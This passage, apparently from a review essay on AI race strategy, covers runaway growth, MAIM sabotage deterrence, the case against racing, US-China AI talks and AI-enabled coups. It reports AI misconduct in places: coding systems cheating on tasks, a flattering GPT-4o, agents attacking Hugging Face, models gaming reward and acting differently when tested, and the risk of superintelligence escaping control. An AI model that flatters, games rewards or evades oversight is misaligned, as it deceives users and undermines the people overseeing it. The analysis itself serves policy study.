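*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

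where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Set *k* to 1, and let the leader start at 1/10 and the follower at 1/11. The leader's output is then 1/(10 − *t*) and the follower's is 1/(11 − *t*).

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

The follower is always exactly one year behind the leader. For example, it reaches an output of 1 in year 10, while the leader reached it in year 9. But as growth speeds up, output increases far more each year, so the same one-year lead becomes an enormous gap in output.

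The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 10, which can't happen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that much depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. If each round takes some minimum time, such as the time needed to train a model, growth can keep accelerating but never becomes infinite. Even then, the leader can pull away. Suppose that a system's capability squares every year, with the leader at 4 and a follower one year behind at 2. After one year they are at 16 and 4, and after two years at 256 and 16, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to 4 to 16.

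Economists disagree about whether growth will accelerate, and Davidson acknowledges that most don't expect AGI to speed it up much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in economic data and concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. The paper also cites a broad range of models that predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because capital has never been able to replace nearly all labour.

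### What could stop a country from outgrowing the rest

Resource limits would stop the leader from pulling away forever. Suppose that output in the example can't exceed 1. The leader reaches that limit in year 9, when it is twice the follower's size, and the follower catches up a year later. The advantage would therefore be temporary unless the leader used it to secure a permanent one. Davidson suggests it could do this by claiming the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead might keep its advantage for good.

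Trade would also weaken the argument. If the two economies in the example were so closely linked that both grew at a rate set by their combined output, the ratio would stay at 1.1. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, as Britain greatly increased its share during the industrial revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt at first because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country whose economy was doubling every year might accept a brief loss.

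Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Instead of inventing the technology themselves, followers can buy the leader's robots and take them apart, or train their own AI on the leader's outputs. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, so Germany ends up with the new technology. To prevent this, Washington would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson doubts it would do so unless a small group had seized power or a bloc of allies had set out to exclude authoritarian countries.

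A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the leader's technology would become much harder to copy once AI did all the research, because there would be no human researchers to bribe or recruit as spies. This might protect designs inside a data centre, but it would not stop a customer from dismantling a robot to copy its design. The commenter believes that even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

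Davidson deliberately leaves out military attack, which may be the biggest gap in the argument. In the example, the ratio takes nine years to rise from 1.1 to 2, then less than 11 months to rise from 2 to 11. Rivals who understood the curve would have years when they were still strong enough to fight but knew they soon would not be. A state that expected the leader's economic growth to end in domination would not be much reassured that the growth broke no rules.

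Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI and used it to acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots that could build copies of themselves. If this stock doubled every month, after nine months the company would have $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, though he later found faster doubling more plausible. The company would also need its government not to intervene during those nine months.

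### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps has a different reason for favouring speed. She wants to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could then help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to an economy. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree about the likely consequences of a move.

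Kreps's argument requires openness that is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's case. He wants the United States to lock down its laboratories, while she approves of the Trump administration's support for AI models that anyone can download. A government could publish its test scores and still guard its algorithms, but it can't expect to keep a two-year lead if it gives away its best models.

Her nuclear example is also poor evidence that the dangerous period ends when a new technology arrives, because all the crises she mentions happened after the atomic bomb had arrived.

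Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, sees speed itself as the danger. He says companies used to hold back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He argues that better testing methods don't explain the change, because if they did, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and companies sold coding systems that cheated on the problems they were given. He worries that armed forces will soon face the same pressure, and that opposing automated systems could escalate a clash before any human understood what was happening.

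He also draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. AI might change the military balance within weeks, leaving no time for that kind of learning.

Brundage's examples show that hurried companies release faulty products, though they don't show that hurried states have more wars. Nobody has yet measured whether serious AI accidents become more common when development speeds up. But if rivals keep their progress secret, as the security dilemma gives them reason to do, a faster race would bring the haste Brundage worries about without the openness Kreps is counting on.

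## The case for deterring any bid for dominance by threat of sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner fears that China would be tempted to attack if it saw it was about to lose the race to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect every major power to feel that temptation when a rival gets close. They want to use it as the basis for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. If they are right, racing for a decisive strategic advantage has little point, because rivals would wreck any project that came near one.

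### How the threat would work

A state has two reasons to prefer sabotage to a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. The rival might use it to develop weapons that nobody could match, and perhaps ways around nuclear deterrence. Or the rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Promises do little to ease either fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia, and that even a developer's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

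A worried state would start by spying on the rival's project. If it saw something alarming, it could sabotage the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, then strike the project's data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets at the moment. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, most companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years.

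Frightened states might attack on thin evidence, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which AI projects would provoke an attack, set out how they would escalate, and open their projects to inspection. They also want states to leave those projects somewhat exposed to attack, because moving AI into bunkers would look like preparing a bid for dominance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney adds that companies could build data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to one with more reliable checks.

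MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence and a recommendation that they keep their own projects open to such sabotage. The prediction could come true without bringing stability, for example if two states kept damaging each other's projects.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what any deterrent needs. The deterring state must draw a line that the other side understands and can't get around, and it must be able to see when the other side crosses it. It also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other side would gain by ignoring the threat, and the other side must care enough about that harm to respond. Abecassis thinks MAIM falls short on most of these requirements.

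### Drawing a line that a rival can see

The main candidate for the line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing such research at once. It is the activity most likely to set off an intelligence explosion.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. Once a rival has AI that can do all the research, it may be very close to an irreversible advantage, and a foreign government would have to notice and respond in whatever time was left. The rival may also cross the line gradually, since AI already helps researchers and each new model helps a little more. If the line were drawn earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, spies would have to judge from abroad when a rival was reaching it. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next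 model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is sudden and obvious, and companies don't profit from gradually moving closer to one. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep automating more of their research, even if they have no interest in dominating anyone.

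Inspections would make the line easier to see, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it would need inspections to see it. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

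Hendrycks and Khoja would start with vague red lines and ordinary espionage, and build up to inspections. This approach depends heavily on how well the spies do. Delaney expects Chinese spies to do well, because American companies probably can't keep them out. He is less sure that Beijing would draw the right conclusion from what they found, because influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

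### How long sabotage delays a programme

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. In a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it, so it might as well continue and hope the programme survives.

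Suppose superintelligence is worth *V* to the state that wants it, and sabotage would stop the project with probability *s*. Giving up is worth nothing, while carrying on is worth (1 − *s*)*V*, which is more than nothing unless sabotage is certain to work. The threat therefore deters only if carrying on also brings a further loss, *k*, greater than (1 − *s*)*V*. If *V* is 10 and sabotage works 80% of the time, *k* must be above 2. Abecassis similarly concludes that if sabotage can only delay a project, the attacker would also have to threaten wider punishment, which makes escalation much more likely.

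Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It would also reveal its intentions by refusing inspections and fortifying its project, and others could then justifiably consider stronger measures. Both effects raise *k*. The first is fairly safe, but the second depends on the fear of a wider conflict, which the critics want to avoid.

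Nuclear history offers some evidence about whether sabotage delays a weapons programme. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Ten years after the raid Iraq still had no bomb, but its programme was larger and better hidden. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or strengthened Iraq's resolve to build one. The question is hard to settle because nobody knows how far Iraq would have gone with the reactor.

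Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. According to MIRI's essay, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran continued to enrich uranium, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. If the comparison holds, a state that relies on sabotage should expect to repeat it for many years, and perhaps eventually to resort to bombing.

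A similar result against an AI project would be a minor setback. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a three-month training run, and training slowed in proportion, the run would take about 11 days longer. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both continue more slowly. He has not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development.

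However, short delays could matter more in AI than they did for Iraq, which was not a few months ahead of a competitor. The United States leads China by about half a year, so an attack that delayed American developers by six months could wipe out their lead. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably sabotage too, because it narrows the gap.

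Developers could also make their AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. A state would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear-armed rival.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Even if sabotage would work, a government might not dare to use it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can deter the attacker in turn. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that risk before hacking an American AI project, and a missile strike on a data centre would be riskier still. Its leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business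 and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change, as they did over nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think that description better fits a bid for total dominance, and they see sabotage as self-defence.

That claim is legally doubtful. Karl Mueller explains, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a pre-emptive war, fought to forestall an imminent attack, may be legal, but a preventive war usually is not. An unfinished AI project is not an attack, so a government that called its destruction self-defence would have to argue that the capability itself was an imminent threat.

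Attribution is another weak point. A country under nuclear attack would usually know who had launched the missiles, but a company whose training run failed might not know it had been sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever the saboteur might be. But they also want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival can't learn this from an attack it mistakes for a software fault. The attacker can reveal itself, but then it invites the retaliation that a covert attack avoids.

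Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. These are one researcher's guesses, and they are less independent than the multiplication assumes, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The standard for success is also low, because a six-month delay might let China draw level but wouldn't stop a determined country from building superintelligence.

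### What would make a state attack

Sabotage under MAIM is a form of preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the 1940s, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union for this reason, before it had a nuclear arsenal. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out what makes such attacks more or less tempting and applies this to AGI. A state might attack to deny AGI to a rival or to keep its own monopoly on it. Burdette and Demelash rate the danger far lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the paper's conclusion as being that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

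A made-up example shows why belief has so much influence. Suppose a leader thinks a rival will achieve dominance with probability *p* unless someone stops it, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. An attack would remove a share *e* of the danger, at an expected cost *C* that includes the risk of a wider war. Attacking then looks worthwhile if

100 × *e* × *p* > *C*.

If *e* is 1/5 and *C* is 10, the leader attacks only if *p* is above 1/2. If the leader hears that the rival's data centres are easier to cripple than expected, and *e* rises to 2/5, that threshold falls to 1/4.

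All of these quantities are the leader's own estimates. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to build a decisive weapon could start a war over a threat that didn't exist, and one that was about to lose might do nothing because it thought AGI was hype. That is why Mueller puts so much weight on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

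Mueller still expects deterrence to hold in most cases. Hostile states have existed throughout history, but wars between states are rare, especially in the past 80 years, and leaders generally avoid risks that they recognise as large. China's leaders may not want to stop American progress. They might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to better use, in which case they would turn to espionage rather than attack. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

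These reasons apply less well to other states and to smaller attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia has a weak AI industry and might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Mueller himself thinks limited or hidden attacks are harder to deter than a major war, because the attacker expects them to take few resources and carry little risk. Such attacks could still escalate.

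### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Mueller describes three ways to avert a preventive attack. Each changes a different part of the inequality above.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, which lowers *e*. A state can defend its data centres, conceal them, or spread the work across enough sites that losing one matters little. If this reduced *e* to 1/20 in the example, an attack would never be worth its cost of 10, even if the rival were certain to dominate. But protection is expensive, and the state has to pay for it in advance. An attacker can also look for what the defender has left exposed. And if attacking costs almost nothing, a state may try it even when it will probably fail.

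Retaliation raises *C*. With *e* at 1/5, an expected cost of 25 would rule out an attack at any value of *p*. The threat has to go beyond damaging the attacker's AI, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to destroy the leader's. Mueller and his RAND colleagues compare this to giving up a rook to take a queen. Harsher threats are harder to believe, especially in response to limited sabotage. Nuclear weapons probably deter a bombing campaign against the American AI industry, but few people would expect Washington to use them over a single damaged data centre.

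Reassurance lowers *p*, or makes losing the race look less terrible. It matters most when a state feels desperate, as Japan did in 1941 when it began a war that proved disastrous. A leader could share technology, let others see what it was doing, or leave its AI industry open to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But a few gestures are unlikely to undo years of hostility, and vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival is confident it could do serious damage. The American industry is large, has a lot of redundancy and is mostly privately owned, so it would be hard to make vulnerable enough even if Washington wanted to.

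A state can't maximise both protection and vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, which would deter an attack without slowing American progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mueller thinks most protective measures would not alarm a rival much, because a well-guarded data centre gives its owner little extra ability to attack.

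Hendrycks and colleagues have reason to disagree, because they think the danger comes from the AI being built in the data centre. Strong protection will probably deter a rival that would attack only because it was easy, but a rival that expects to be subjugated if the project succeeds might see the new defences as a reason to attack before they are finished.

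## The case that racing defeats itself

The cases for racing and for sabotage both assume that superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that nobody should race to build superintelligence. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI.

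### Where the racers' premises lead

Katzke and Futerman take two premises from the people they criticise. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either premise, but they argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid of racing.

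A rival that expects the project to leave it disarmed might launch a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid this, and think none of them works. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide the project, but its electricity use, construction and supply chains would reveal it. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

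If spies can steal the model, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little by racing. Better security could prevent the theft, but the rival may then use force instead. The tightest security would also concentrate the work in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

The first of the three escapes is more plausible than Katzke and Futerman allow. Chinese companies build frontier models to make money, so China could get close to superintelligence before its leaders understood its military importance. The United States would then be racing a rival with no motive to attack. But it would have to win before China's leaders realized what was at stake, while American officials and executives talked openly about dominance.

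Even without a war, the leader might lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely, and would do more harm, if the racers are right that AI would give the leader a decisive military advantage. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner. It would need to be far ahead of rival AI systems, which probably couldn't happen unless AI was improving extremely fast. Methods that controlled one model might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

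A leading country that escaped both dangers could still lose its democracy. The company, project head or agency that controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country too, which would make a coup far more likely. A race would also push developers to keep their work secret from legislators and voters.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build. But the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. Suppose loss of control and these two dangers each have a 10% chance of striking a state that has escaped the ones before it. The state's chance of escaping all three is 0.9³, or about 73%, so building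 carries a 27% risk and holding back, at 20%, is safer. Modest changes to these invented numbers reverse the answer, so whether racing is irrational depends on how large the dangers are and can't be settled from the premises alone.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk": a rival could overtake the state that started the race, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They regard the first two as familiar from earlier arms races and the third as new.

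At most one state can win, and it may not be the United States. AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a reckless competitor has an advantage over a careful one. A country that starts a race to keep a dangerous rival from winning could therefore end up helping the most careless developer win.

War could start without anyone planning a preventive attack. A race would push armed forces to automate faster and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker nuclear powers might even let machines decide when to launch, and see a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. A secret cyberattack could also disable a state's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides entered a confrontation expecting to win. And much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over even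 without a race.

They are less worried for now than Katzke and Futerman about a deliberate attack on an AI programme. Most leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one of them bombing a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. Visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change that. Until then, leaders who don't believe in superintelligence may also be careless about losing control of it.

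As evidence for the third risk, Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. They say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal that training uses to reinforce behaviour. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good test results are less reassuring. In the 2023 expert survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This evidence suggests that developers don't yet have methods they could safely rely on in a hurry, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would try to take over.

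### If control turns out to be easy

Supporters of racing often reply that developing AI faster helps researchers learn to control it. Researchers can't be sure that methods developed on weak systems will work on strong ones until they have strong ones to study. AI may also soon do much of the safety research. Slowing AI down would then slow safety research as well.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer this in *Against racing to AGI* with a simple calculation. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is replaced twice as soon, and researchers have half as long to learn from it before a more dangerous one arrives. The calculation leaves out any extra money or AI labour that a race might bring to safety research, though they expect most of both to go towards making AI more capable. They also point out that much safety research consists of testing whether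 a system is too dangerous to release. Finding that it is too dangerous helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

If AI turned out to be easy to control, the argument against racing would lose one of its main premises, but the other dangers would remain and some might get worse. A rival has more reason to fear a superintelligence that reliably obeys the American government than one that might turn on that government, and a would-be dictator also needs an obedient system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower dangers that could arise even if every system did as its user asked. Rapid change could disrupt one institution after another until society broke down, or competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

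### If the rival will race anyway

*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which winning alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of winning alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. With A's payoff first, this gives:

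| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but on these numbers A still never does worse by racing. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even a slight suspicion that B will race is therefore enough to make A race. For holding back to be the better choice when B does the same, it has to be worth more to A than winning alone. They think cooperation would bring further benefits, which could make it worth more. They also mention that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would be a reason to hold back even if B raced, but they leave this out of their tables.

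They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival certain to race regardless. They think no such rival exists, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. Aschenbrenner would reply that the United States can't stake its survival on Chinese restraint when a secret programme could overtake it within months. The risk of provoking China matters most if Beijing has not yet decided to race. If it already has, American restraint would do much less good unless it came with an agreement that Washington could verify.

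### If the advantage is large but not decisive

If superintelligence made a country's armed forces much stronger but left its rivals able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, those rivals would have far less reason to risk a war to stop it. The leader would still gain a valuable advantage. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't rule out competing for such an advantage. They object only to a race to superintelligence, which they distinguish from the broader American aim of staying ahead in technology.

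The case for racing would also be weaker if no lead in AI were decisive. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, so the United States is wrong to treat it like the race for the atomic bomb. A country that lost the race would then have time to catch up. A racer could answer that even a few years of superiority over China would be valuable, but that is a much weaker reason to accept a risk of catastrophe than a decisive advantage would be.

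In this case, the danger of losing control of an AI shrinks less than the other dangers. An AI could do enormous harm without being able to defeat every army, and competitors might still rush to build it for profit or a temporary military edge.

### An agreement not to build it

Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to develop superintelligence and to verify each other's compliance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

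In a stag hunt, the checks on compliance don't have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. If the other state complies with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for building. Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, so even weak evidence of compliance would be enough to justify it.

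This result depends on scoring domination by a rival as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If domination is scored at −30 instead, *q* has to be above about 79%. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race should also score terribly, because it might end in war or extinction. But a government that fears its rival more than it fears AI will demand very good evidence, and many advocates of racing think this way.

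Getting that evidence is the hardest part of the proposal. In earlier work, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into a state's wider economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. Satellites could detect the construction of those data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips could provide further checks, and a state could protect its military secrets by running its armed forces' AI elsewhere.

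The weak point is the claim that such a project would look different from an ordinary one. Companies already use enormous data centres to train and run commercial models, and satellite images can't show whether the next model will be a better coding assistant or the start of an intelligence explosion. An inspector would have to look inside, which raises again the problem that led Vaynman and Volpe to place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

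Monitoring compute would also become less useful over time. Katzke and Futerman concede that their checks would be harder to carry out if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement based on monitoring large data centres could therefore delay the danger by years, but probably not end it.

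Opponents of racing also disagree about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the dangers, the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep them to the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to even small violations. The Soviet Union secretly kept making biological weapons after signing a treaty banning them, which is a reason not to rely on shared fear alone.

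### A cartel of states and companies

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of restricting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and set common standards for military systems, such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and help with compliance costs, and companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets. Miles Brundage also calls for baseline standards, verification and incentives, and the collection's editors think a cartel might provide them.

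The cartel would be most useful for things like drones, where a rival wants to know whether a particular system is a weapon. It would do much less about superintelligence. A company could train a dangerous general-purpose model for civilian customers without breaking any rule about military systems, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave off the watermark.

Countries can cooperate in some ways without inspections. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for controlling AI, even with competitors. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research may be harder, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful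 to an army.

### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using its new name for AI in general, while China called it the AI Dialogue. In their statements, both included in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

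The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is close to what Rendall and colleagues recommend. The incident channel could also help keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither measure limits what the two countries build or lets one inspect the other's work.

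Before Trump's trip to China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the promised exchange, or whether the leaders' meeting was meant to count as one.

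The understanding that Bessent described afterwards calls for human involvement in all military decisions made with AI and rules out autonomous AI in "major military actions". According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how this will work. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reported Bessent as saying that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the US government had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

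## The case that the developer itself could seize power

Katzke and Futerman warn that a country could win the race to superintelligence and then lose its democracy to whoever controls the winning system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the most detailed account of how that could happen. They think a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They consider heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials best placed to do it.

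The argument is about AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, which was far beyond anything available when the argument was made. It includes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. A leader might start with much smaller ambitions, or come to believe that nobody else could prevent a catastrophe.

### Why rulers need other people

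Rulers depend on soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or leak it to the press. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line obeyed, but the refusals caused an uproar, and Nixon resigned within a year.

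Someone planning a coup needs some soldiers to join and the rest to stand aside. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution, so even suggesting a coup to a colleague is dangerous. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need to ask them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument about dictators, and Davidson and colleagues extend it to elected presidents and company heads. They also think such a coup would be unusually hard to reverse. A general strike would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped carry it out.

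### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is AI that openly serves a single leader, which could come about without anyone intending a coup. Suppose an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and its suppliers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order. Similarly, a company might train the AIs that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, because stricter ethical limits would slow the work, but some of the steps towards a coup may be legal.

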